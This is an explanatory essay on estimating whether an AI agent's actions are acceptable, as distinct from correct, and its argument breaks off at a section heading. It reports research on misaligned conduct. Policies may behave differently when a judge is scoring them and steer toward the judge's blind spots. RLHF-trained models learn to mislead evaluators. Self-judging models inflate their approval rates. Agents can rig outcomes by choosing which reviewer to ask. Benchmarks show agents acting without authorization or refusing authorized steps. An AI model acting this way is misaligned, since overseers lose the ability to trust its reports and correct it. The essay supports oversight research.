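# Uncertainty about whether an AI system's behavior is acceptable, compared with uncertainty about whether its answers are correct

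## What an uncertainty estimate is about

Uncertainty estimation means measuring how likely a prediction is to be wrong. A weather service does this when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, does this when it gives an answer with a stated confidence of 90%. Research on uncertainty in language models has mostly dealt with correctness, such as whether a stated fact is true or a piece of code works. But developers also use these models as agents, which run commands and edit files on someone's behalf, and an agent can also be uncertain about whether an action is acceptable. For example, it can predict with near certainty that a command will delete a directory but be unable to estimate whether the directory's owner would allow that.

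*Answer uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether an output is factually correct or will succeed at its task. *Acceptability uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether an action is permissible under a stated standard.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to clear space on its servers. The company is the *principal*, the person or organization on whose behalf an AI system acts. The agent is the *policy*, the machine learning term for the system that produces the answers or actions. A smaller model, the *judge*, reads and scores each command before it runs. A senior engineer then reviews some of the commands, with full access to the logs and as much time as she needs. Her verdicts are the *oversight signal*, which everyone involved treats as the truth about whether a command was acceptable.

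### The label decides the unknown

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of the field, that a model's uncertainty has no ground truth. Researchers therefore have to test an uncertainty score against some other property that does have one, and the property they choose determines what the score means.

Suppose a company trains a classifier to assign a number between 0 and 1 to each command the agent proposes. If the training labels record whether the command ran without an error, the number estimates the chance that it will run successfully. If the labels record the senior engineer's verdicts, the number estimates the chance that she will approve the command. The inputs and training procedure can be identical. For a command that wipes the customer backups, the first classifier might output 0.99 and the second 0.05, and both estimates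 could be right because they are about different outcomes.

Smaller choices of label matter too. A grader that requires an exact match will mark "$0.10" wrong when the reference answer is "10 cents", while one that compares meanings will accept it. Liang and colleagues criticize papers for using these different graders, often without stating which, and then comparing the results as if they measured the same thing. The problem is worse for agents, because whether one step of a long task succeeded can depend on what happens later. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that someone has to decide what counts as success at a step, and that this decision determines which real-world quantity the estimate describes.

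Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 test their uncertainty scores against correctness. Eleven test whether an answer is based on the documents supplied, six whether a model's own signals of uncertainty agree with one another, and three whether the question has a valid answer at all (some papers do more than one). None of these tests concerns whether a behavior is permitted. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues had similarly observed in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) that most proposed estimates are tested for calibration against correct responses, which suits them to accepting or rejecting answers and little else. The survey's counts cover one research community, and work on models that score outputs for harm or human preference has developed largely separately.

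### Measuring the quality of an estimate

Suppose the judge has scored four commands, and the senior engineer has reviewed them.

| Proposed command | Judge's probability that it is acceptable | Engineer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary build files | 0.9 | acceptable |
| Restart a test server | 0.6 | acceptable |
| Delete last year's customer backups | 0.7 | unacceptable |
| Copy the customer list to an outside server | 0.2 | unacceptable |

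*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the judge gives each of a hundred commands an 80% chance of being acceptable and the engineer approves about eighty of them, the judge is calibrated at that level. If she approves sixty, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A judge can be calibrated without distinguishing acceptable commands from unacceptable ones. For example, a judge that gave 50% to every command in the table would be perfectly calibrated, because half of them are acceptable.

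*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks acceptable cases above unacceptable ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable case scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has four pairs of an acceptable and an unacceptable case. The judge orders three correctly and one incorrectly (0.6 for the restart against 0.7 for the backups), so its AUROC is 0.75. Dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.75, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

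The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between probability and outcome, where the outcome *y* is 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score for the table is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.175. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. A forecaster whose belief is 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, and 0.30 if it reports 1.

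*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the cases into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. If the table's cases are split into two bins at 0.5, the upper bin has an average probability of 0.73 and an observed frequency of 0.67, the lower bin has 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.10. With ten bins, each command has its own bin and the ECE is 0.35. Having only four cases exaggerates the effect of binning, but the effect also occurs in real data. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which of two methods looks better.

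These measures can disagree sharply on the same forecasts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis, state its chance of settling each, and then try to settle them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 0.617, but it solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had forecast 50% for every problem, and a forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. Yet the forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70. Part of the overconfidence may come from the design, because the model picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated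 at 50% or higher, and any noisy forecaster will look overconfident on cases chosen for their high forecasts.

Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on how the estimates are used. If the senior engineer has time to review fifty commands a day, she needs to find the fifty most doubtful ones, and estimates with good discrimination will let her do that even if every probability is off. If the company's rule is to review any command with more than a 5% chance of being unacceptable, how well that rule works depends on calibration.

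On questions with an answer key, models differ a great deal in how accurate their stated probabilities are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released before the current generation on 200 four-choice questions. Someone who guesses at random and says 25% each time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. The best models scored 0.103, the worst scored 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than that guesser.

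### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Uncertainty is *reducible*, or epistemic, if more data or more thought would remove it, and *irreducible*, or aleatoric, if it would remain however much data one gathered. If the judge is unsure whether a deletion was acceptable because it doesn't know whether a second copy of the files exists, its uncertainty is reducible. If ten careful engineers know everything about the case and still split six to four, anyone trying to predict the verdict of a randomly chosen engineer faces irreducible uncertainty.

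The standard way to separate them imagines many versions of a model, each consistent with the training data, and splits the total uncertainty about an outcome *y*, given an input *x*, into two parts:

H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

Here θ stands for the parameters of one version, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The expected entropy on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual versions, and counts as irreducible. The mutual information, I, measures how much the versions' predictions differ, and counts as reducible. If two equally plausible versions of the judge both give a command a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it irreducible. If one version gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but all of it comes from the difference between the versions, which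 more data could resolve.

A company deploys a language model with a single set of parameters, and with only one version, the disagreement term is zero by construction. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula then classifies all of the model's uncertainty as irreducible, even where the model merely lacks a fact. Practitioners use substitutes for the missing versions, such as several lightly retrained copies.

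The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on what one can find out. A coin toss is the textbook case of irreducible chance, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues observe that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. One question in ConfidenceBench asks for the color of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on April 1, 2026. A model can't work that out by reasoning, but it could learn the answer from a photograph. An agent could often get the information it lacks by messaging its principal, so whether its uncertainty is reducible may depend on whether it can ask.

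### A cheap judge that knows when to ask

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed that an AI agent act on uncertainty about what people want from it. The uncertainty would come from a reward model, which learns from preferences to score outputs. When the reward model was very uncertain, the agent could defer to a human or fall back on cautious behavior. The paper warned that, on inputs unlike the training data, this would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could then provide.

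Google DeepMind applied the idea in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), its April 2025 safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks). Shah, Irpan and colleagues hope that human reviewers with AI help will be able to determine whether a given action is acceptable, but they expect this to be far too expensive to do for every action of a powerful system. Reviewing only a sample would probably keep the system safe on average, but could miss rare failures that do great damage. They therefore assign most of the reviewing to a judge that is cheaper, and usually weaker, than the system it oversees.

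A weak judge will make mistakes, but the arrangement can still work because the judge can pass hard cases up for careful review instead of settling every case itself. To do that, it has to recognize which cases are hard, so Shah and colleagues want it to have "well-calibrated uncertainty with respect to the most reliable oversight signal available". In the company's case, the engineer should, on careful review, approve about 80% of the commands that the judge gives an 80% chance of being acceptable.

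The label that phrase names is a verdict on acceptability, and the verdict can be wrong. If the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of harm, a judge perfectly calibrated to her verdicts will be confident that commands that cause it are fine. Shah and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the plan that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modeling the bias and correcting for it.

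A model gains this kind of calibration without extra work, they write, when it trains directly on the target cases under a proper scoring rule. Most judges are instead general-purpose language models instructed to evaluate something, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes them as systematically overconfident. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a scheme much like DeepMind's, in which an inexpensive judge called JEV decides the cases it is confident about and a stronger judge decides the rest. Some of the results are encouraging. Swapping the order of the two answers under comparison changed JEV's verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but its confidence was 0.9 or more in only 3 of those, so sending cases below 0.9 to the stronger judge would have caught nearly all of them. On prose with no reference answer, however, every language-model judge in the test was confident even though its accuracy was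 near chance. This result is more worrying for DeepMind's purpose, because judgments of acceptability often have no reference answer either.

Shah and colleagues list three techniques they consider promising for improving uncertainty estimates, but the supporting papers are all about answers. The first technique is to train a model to state its confidence in words, which *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) developed on elementary mathematics problems. The second is to sample several answers and check whether they agree in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) found that the resulting score predicts whether answers are correct on two question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. The third is to read uncertainty from a model's internal activations with a simple classifier, or probe. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), the probe's training label is the disagreement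 in meaning among sampled answers, and its purpose is to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact. Any of these techniques might carry over to acceptability, but Shah and colleagues propose calibrating to a careful reviewer's verdict, and the experiments used other labels.

Shah and colleagues name two difficulties that better techniques may not remove. A policy may be able to tell that a judge is scoring it, and behave differently as a result. Calibration is also measured on a particular set of cases, such as this month's commands, of which the engineer approved 80%. It is evidence about next month's commands only if they resemble this month's, and a policy working against the judge has an incentive to make them differ, by steering toward actions on which the judge is confident and wrong. Shah and colleagues compare the problem to defending computer networks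 against human attackers, and remark that AI systems more often assume an unchanging environment.

More powerful systems will also raise questions that people themselves are very unsure about. Telling the judge to seek guidance when in doubt presupposes that someone further up has a better answer. When the judge reports 60% because it has not seen a file, passing the case to the engineer resolves the doubt. When it reports 60% because careful engineers split six to four, the engineer will reach a verdict, but a different engineer might well have reached the opposite one. The number alone does not show which situation the judge is in.

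## Correct and acceptable: two different probabilities

A judge that reports 60% may be missing a file or may be unsure of a rule, and with exact definitions one can work out how much of its doubt comes from each. Suppose the company asks its agent to free disk space on a server, and the agent proposes to delete some old database backups. Call that action *a*, and call everything the agent has seen so far *x*: the request, the directory listing, the output of earlier commands. Let *S* be 1 if the deletion does its job by a stated test, say that at least 200 gigabytes are free ten minutes later, and 0 otherwise. Let *A* be 1 if the senior engineer, with the full logs and as much time as she needs, would judge the deletion permissible under the company's standard, and 0 otherwise. Then

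P(correct) = P(S = 1 | a, x)

P(acceptable) = P(A = 1 | a, x)

For a question rather than a command, *S* = 1 means that the answer is true. Each event needs a precisely stated test. For example, "the engineer approves" does not specify which engineer, what she sees, or whether she decides before or after the deletion. Any of these could change the probability.

An agent can be sure or unsure of either event, which gives four cases.

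| | Sure about permission | Unsure about permission |
|---|---|---|
| Sure about success | The agent's account can delete the files, and a written company policy requires deleting backups after 90 days. | The agent's account can delete the files, but nobody has told it whether the company still needs them. |
| Unsure about success | The database's owner has asked for the deletion, but another program may have the files open, in which case the space stays occupied until that program closes them. | The files are on another team's drive. The agent doesn't know whether its account works there or whether that team would agree. |

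Being sure whether an action is permitted can mean being sure that it isn't. If the company's lawyers have ordered everyone to preserve the files, P(correct) could be 0.99 and P(acceptable) 0.01.

All four cases can occur because some changes affect one probability but not the other. The lawyers' order doesn't affect whether the command runs, and a program that holds the files open doesn't affect what the owner allows. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses changes of this kind to test agents that handle personnel records and servers. In 54 of its 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent lacks explicit authorization for a binding or high-impact step. The test also has 24 controls, in which the user supplies whatever was missing. Authorizing a step changes the right decision from holding back to acting, but it doesn't change whether the software would carry out the step,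 so an agent that considered only its chance of success would treat both versions the same way. With no added safeguards, GPT-4o held back in 53% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 19 of the 24 controls. Claude Opus 4.6 held back in 62% and completed only 7. Both are older models, and 24 controls is a small sample, but neither model came close to acting only when it had what it needed.

One inequality does connect the two probabilities:

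P(succeeds and is unacceptable) ≥ P(correct) − P(acceptable)

With P(correct) at 0.99 and P(acceptable) at 0.86, the agent has at least a 13% chance of successfully doing something it shouldn't. A skilled agent completes nearly all of its unacceptable deletions, including some that a less skilled agent would fail to carry out.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) proposes a prompt that comes closer to this distinction than other existing agent methods. At each step, the agent reports its confidence that the action moves the task forward and, separately, its uncertainty about whether the user has fully specified the goal. If that uncertainty is high enough, the agent asks for clarification. The prompt was tested on simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. Averaged over five models, it raised the F1 score for asking,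 which penalizes both missed and needless questions, by 73% over a prompt that elicits a single confidence. But a fully specified request can still be unacceptable. "Delete every backup older than 30 days" leaves out no detail, so uncertainty about the request should be near zero even if the person asking has no authority over the backups.

### How facts enter a judgment of permission

Whether the engineer would approve depends partly on what the deletion would do. If *o* stands for a possible outcome, then

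P(acceptable) = Σₒ P(o) × P(acceptable | o)

P(o) is a belief about the world, namely how likely *o* is to happen. P(acceptable | o) is how likely the engineer would be to approve if she knew *o* would happen, so it is a belief about the standard.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the backups are redundant, meaning that another intact copy exists. It expects the engineer to accept the deletion with probability 0.95 if they are redundant and 0.05 if they aren't. Then

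P(acceptable) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *p* is p(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. Here it is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204. The law of total variance splits it in two:

Var(A) = Var[P(acceptable | o)] + E[P(acceptable | o) × (1 − P(acceptable | o))]

The variance on the right measures how much the chance of approval varies with the outcome. That chance is 0.95 for one outcome and 0.05 for the other, a difference of 0.9, so the part of the doubt due to the facts is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.0729. The expectation is the doubt that would remain if the agent knew the outcome. This part is due to the standard, and it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 whether or not the backups are redundant. So about 61% of the agent's doubt about permission comes from doubt about whether a second copy exists.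 The arithmetic resembles the entropy formula for reducible uncertainty, with possible outcomes in place of possible versions of the model.

A second agent has tested the second copy and knows the backups are redundant, but has no idea whether the company allows their deletion. Its P(acceptable) is 0.5, and all of its variance comes from uncertainty about the standard. A third agent also knows the backups are redundant and puts the chance of approval at 0.86.

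| What the agent believes | P(acceptable) | Variance from the facts | Variance from the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably redundant, and the engineer's view depends on that | 0.86 | 0.0729 | 0.0475 |
| Certainly redundant, no idea what the company allows | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Certainly redundant, and the company probably allows it | 0.86 | 0 | 0.1204 |

Two of these agents report 0.86 for different reasons. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a mathematical framework for dependable machine behavior, recognizes that the applicable norm, the context and the system's estimate of the state of the world may each be unreliable. It scores uncertainty as one minus the probability of the most likely verdict and penalizes the system in proportion to that score. Both agents would score 0.14. The penalty would make both more cautious, as intended, but it would give neither a reason to open the files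 rather than write to the engineer.

### When to investigate and when to ask

The agent that hasn't confirmed the second copy should investigate. Deleting immediately has a 14% chance of being unacceptable. If the agent checks first and deletes only when it finds an intact copy, that chance falls to 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. Checking takes time and adds a 0.5% chance that the agent will keep backups the engineer would have let it delete anyway.

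Nguyen-Hien and colleagues recommend valuing such steps by expected information gain, the average amount by which an experiment reduces entropy. On their account, uncertainty is reducible if some available experiment would reduce it, and a question to the user counts as an experiment. The agent at 0.86 starts with 0.58 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, and checking for a second copy removes 0.30 bits on average. The agent at 0.5 starts with one bit. Looking at the copy again would remove none of it, but a definite answer from the engineer would remove all of it, so the agent should ask.

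Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove that looking things up sometimes can't replace asking the user. If the user gives the same instruction in two worlds, and every lookup open to the agent returns the same results in both, then under any policy the agent is equally likely in each world to act before asking its first question. For example, the owner of the backups on the server might be finished with them in one world and keeping them for an audit in the other. If nothing on the server records the difference, searching more or reasoning more carefully won't make the agent hold back more often in the audit case.

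In one of their experiments, models searched for a flight reservation under a name that matched two reservations. When the search displayed one and reported a count of two, Claude Opus 5.5 and two recent GPT models opened the other reservation and never cancelled. When the search returned one reservation and gave no sign of another, the same three models cancelled in 93% to 100% of runs. A model can therefore be cautious in one interface but not in another that hides the relevant fact.

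Asking can't always replace reading either. In another task from Zhao and colleagues, a user tells the agent to delete a folder and adds that it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. The instruction was clear but rested on a mistake that the agent could have caught. Zhao and colleagues would therefore have an agent look when a read-only check can settle a claim and ask when none can. Before the user loses the chance to object, the agent must confirm each claim behind the action with evidence, resolve it through the user's answer, or disclose it while the action can still be undone. Similarly, if the engineer approves the deletion because she wrongly assumes a second copy exists, she has approved a different action from the one the agent is about to take.

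It also matters whether the agent asks for information or for permission. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a system that checks each change a customer-service agent proposes, on the principle that "Missing context is not permission." When a customer explains why they want to cancel, the system records the reason, tests it against the written policy, and then shows the customer the exact cancellation and its consequences to confirm. In the server case, "those are from last year's migration" would tell the agent what the backups are without authorizing it to delete them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian likewise give each kind of gap its own remedy. The agent should ask for a missing detail, run one limited check on a state it can't confirm, and request explicit approval for a step nobody has authorized.

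Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that an agent unsure what its principal wants should act without asking when a single action is acceptable under every preference the principal might have. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the company would rather lose its oldest backups or its largest ones, but clearing a temporary cache would free enough space and nobody could object. The agent should then clear the cache without asking about the backups. Li and colleagues find that models have trouble with this case and often intervene when a justified action is already available.

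### Whether acceptability is just another fact

How the agent's doubt divides between the facts and the standard depends on which possible outcomes it lists. Suppose the 5% chance that the engineer would refuse to let redundant backups be deleted came entirely from the possibility of a legal order to preserve them. If the agent added "there is such an order" to its list, that doubt would move from the standard to the facts. If it added "the engineer approves," all 0.1204 would count as doubt about the facts.

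A skeptic can use this to argue that acceptability needs no separate treatment, because there is only one kind of uncertainty, about two different questions. On this view, whether the engineer would approve is a question with an answer, just like whether the disk will have 200 gigabytes free. An agent can assign a probability to either, and anyone can score both forecasts in the same way.

The skeptic is right that uncertainty about acceptability needs no mathematics of its own. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of an agent's uncertainty over a whole task, under which a well-calibrated agent should on average be less uncertain on runs that earn a higher reward. The reward is usually success or failure, but the definition still works if the reward is the engineer's verdict, as do the Brier score and AUROC. Nguyen-Hien and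 colleagues want a single framework for a model's lack of knowledge and the ambiguity of a user's request, and they distinguish the two by which experiments reduce them.

Uncertainty about acceptability needs no separate treatment only if a verdict exists, someone can collect it, it stays the same between the forecast and the action, and the agent can't change it. A verdict on free disk space meets these conditions fairly well, but a verdict on whether an action is permitted may not.

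There may be no actual verdict on whether an action is acceptable. The engineer reviews only some commands, so for the rest her verdict is hypothetical. That is tolerable if the company specifies who would review, with what information and when. A worse problem arises when a written standard contradicts itself. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined the February 2026 system prompt, or standing instructions, of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. One part of the prompt contained an order to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool, and the instructions for committing code contained an order to "NEVER" use it. During a commit, an agent could know every relevant fact and still find no answer in the text about whether using the tool was allowed.

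Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that nobody can check whether an action is what the user wanted. A system can predict whether an action will follow a rule, such as a spending limit, and confirm it afterwards. Intent can't be confirmed this way, they say, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind and intent has no formal definition to check against. This is a strong argument against labeling an agent's reading of its user "verified", which is their main target. It has less force against a forecast of the engineer's verdict, since she can write her verdict down. But her verdict may differ from what the company cared about. For example, she could approve a deletion that the owner of the data never wanted.

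The gap is wider if "acceptable" means acceptable all things considered. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes people as uncertain about what the normative truth is, whether there is one, and how anyone would find out. We can estimate the probability that a named reviewer would approve of a behavior without settling those questions, so the estimate can't settle them. The next section discusses which reviewer or rule should define the standard.

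Verdicts on whether an agent's actions were acceptable are harder to collect than records of success. A script can log free disk space after every command. In the database tasks of AgentBench, a test suite for agents, the grader compares the final state of the tables with a reference. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an agent that guesses a record's identifier correctly gets the same score as one that verified it. These success labels are easy to produce, but they don't show whether the agent was entitled to act. Judging permission also requires labels for individual actions, because an unauthorized deletion at step 12 is still unauthorized even if the task succeeds at step 40. Of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed, only four provide labels for every turn.

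Developers can use ratings and complaints instead, but Bhatia and Neuman consider these a poor substitute because they measure what users tolerate. A user who never notices that the backups are gone will never complain. Bhatia and Neuman call this a calibration paradox, because designers must tune a threshold for intent against a noisy proxy for something they can't observe. The difficulty with the engineer's verdict is mostly cost. The company can pay her to review a random sample of commands, but the size of the sample limits how finely it can test the forecasts.

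Verdicts can also expire, as when an order on Tuesday to preserve files overrides Monday's approval to delete them. *Authorization Closure Graph* handles this by having each confirmation authorize one execution of one exact action, so any change to the action or its consequences requires a new confirmation. Facts about success change too, for example when a software update breaks a command, but a broken command usually produces an error message, while a withdrawn permission may leave no trace on the server. A verdict can also depend on how the action turned out. Bhatia and Neuman warn of outcome bias in feedback given afterwards. Someone who would have refused a risky deletion beforehand may approve it once it has done no harm, so approval beforehand and approval afterwards are different events to forecast.

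The condition that the agent can't change the verdict is the most likely to fail. Developers often train models to produce outputs that people or judges approve of, and this rewards persuasion as well as quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two small models of that period. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model toward outputs that people would rate highly. On programming problems, the share of programs that human evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, while the share that were correct barely changed. On questions about long passages, with one of the two reward models tested, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The evaluators had three minutes per question and ten per program, so a careful reviewer with unlimited time might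 have made fewer mistakes.

AI judges are vulnerable too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the ones it accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. The inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded true correctness instead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), also on mathematical reasoning, an AI judge's accuracy fell steadily under ordinary training but stayed stable when a second model argued with the first.

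All of these experiments concern correct answers, so the skeptic can fairly reply that training corrupts judgments of correctness as well. But Zhou could detect the inflation because each problem had an answer that neither the policy nor the judge had seen, and Wen and colleagues had answer keys and test programs. When the engineer's approval is the measure of acceptable behavior, a policy that learns to describe its deletions in a way that wins her approval also raises the measured rate of acceptable behavior, and a forecast of her approval would remain calibrated. Finding the problem would take a better signal, such as a second reviewer who works from the raw logs and never reads the agent's account.

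Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own solution before using the proposed one, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. This also relies on a feature of mathematics, because a judge can solve an arithmetic problem without seeing anyone else's answer but has to look at a deletion to decide whether it is acceptable.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, state the condition under which the skeptic is right in substance as well as form. They consider an agent that learns what to aim for while it is already acting. They call the learning process *uninfluenceable* if the agent's conclusions about the right standard *R*, after any history *h* of actions and observations, come from

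P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible state of the environment, including the people in it. The environment alone determines how likely each standard is. The agent's actions only help it find out which environment it is in, so it learns the standard the same way it learns any other fact.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the answer. If the parents are certain to agree but the child doesn't know on what, asking either one reveals a fact that was already there. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child can't shift the expected answer, but the process is influenceable. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother then makes banking certainly right and asking the father makes it certainly wrong, so nothing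 about the world settles the matter before the child asks. If the child knows in advance what each parent will say, it can pick a career by picking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues call that process *riggable*, and show that it can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss under every standard it is considering in order to steer which one it "learns".

A similar problem arises with the server. Suppose one engineer approves nearly every deletion, another refuses nearly every one, and the agent has worked with both. The agent can report a 95% chance of approval and be perfectly calibrated, because it chooses which engineer to ask. That number is evidence about the deletion only if the company decides whose verdict counts before the agent sends its request.

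## Acceptable by whose standard

The company could define "acceptable" by a senior engineer's verdict, what the user wants, what a written policy allows, the judgment of a pool of raters, or what is morally right. These standards can lead to different verdicts on the same action, so P(acceptable) is undefined until the company picks one.

Suppose the manager of the support team asks the agent to delete last year's recordings of customer calls. In some, customers describe burns from a heater the company sells. None of these customers has sued, and no legal order covers the recordings. The company's written policy is to keep recordings for two years. Six of ten engineers, giving their own opinion and ignoring the policy, would delete the recordings because the calls are full of private details.

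| Standard | Label | Who can supply it | What is reducible | Verdict on the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Whether the manager would approve | The manager | Nearly all of the doubt, by asking her | Acceptable |
| What a written policy allows | Whether the text permits the action | Someone with authority to interpret it | Doubt about which clause applies, but not about a clause with no settled meaning | Unacceptable |
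| What a pool of raters says | The votes of a stated pool | The raters | Doubt about how the votes will divide, but not about how an unknown rater will vote | 60% say acceptable |
| What is morally right | Whether the action is in fact permissible | Nobody whose word settles it | Doubt about the facts, and perhaps some moral doubt, through argument | Disputed |

A well-calibrated judge could report 0.97, 0.02 or 0.6 for this deletion, depending on which verdict it forecasts.

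Only the manager can say what she wants. (A later section covers how an agent might infer it without asking.) Even this label is conditional, because she may not know about the burns and might change her mind if she did. She is also only one employee, and the company may want something else. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated many requests that make clear what the user wants but may not be acceptable. In one, a user who presents to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%. A model can be sure what this user wants and still be unsure whether a policy on honesty allows it.

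### What a written policy settles

Anyone can read a written policy, but it may not cover the action in question. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) built a test of how well a model complies with whatever rulebook it is given. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including financial regulations and the behavior specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own models. Three language models judged which obligations an AI assistant could obey or break in a single response. By majority vote, 68% of the obligations in the developers' specifications qualified, but only 25% of those in the conduct regulations. Regulations mostly bind firms. For example, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people learn they are talking to an AI. That duty falls on the provider, so it doesn't directly determine whether a particular reply is acceptable.

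Even when a policy applies, its readers may disagree about whether a response complies with it. Rhodes and Singer scored the same stored responses with three different judges. The models' ranking stayed the same, but one model's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by as much as 0.22 depending on the judge. A company could therefore use these scores to choose the more compliant of two models, but not to enforce a rule such as deploying only models that score above 0.8.

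Zhang and colleagues gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them to judge whether 5,000 responses complied with it. On average, the models flagged 40% of the responses as violations or ambiguous. They agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if they had flagged that many at random. This gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The requests were designed to force a choice between values, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher. *SpecEval* (2025) reports a similar statistic of only 0.15 for agreement between a model judge and a human, but it used only one annotator.

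Most of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined came from different readings of the specification rather than from oversight. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged the curriculum compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Other cases involved a conflict within the specification, such as between assuming the user's best intentions and withholding risky information. When the five OpenAI models gave very different responses to a request, all five responses violated the specification 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when the responses were similar. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the specification itself is at fault, since such varied responses should usually include an acceptable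 one, though those requests may also just have been harder.

A judge who is uncertain about a vague clause can't resolve that uncertainty by rereading it. The company can resolve it by issuing a ruling, but the ruling adds something new to the policy. Until then, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) observes, annotators and training algorithms have a lot of discretion over which outputs rank higher.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no policy could ever close all such gaps, at least where harm is concerned. Let *O* be the truth about which states of the world are harmful, and let *I* be the information in a specification. Young's theorem is that

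I(O; I) < H(O)

The left side is the amount of information the specification gives about harm, and the right side is the total amount there is to know about harm. The proof is that harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks.

This doesn't follow, because a document can fully describe something outside itself. If "harm" meant deleting any of 40 files on a list that the lawyers keep, the policy could include the list, and the two sides would be equal. Young's proof assumes the gap it is supposed to establish. A weaker claim is much more plausible: when people mean different things by "harm", no single text can match them all. In Young's example, a hospital system must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. The system could predict every medical outcome and still be unable to determine which choice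 does less harm.

Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree when they label harm. But that replaces the question of what is harmful with the question of what raters say is harmful.

### What a split vote means

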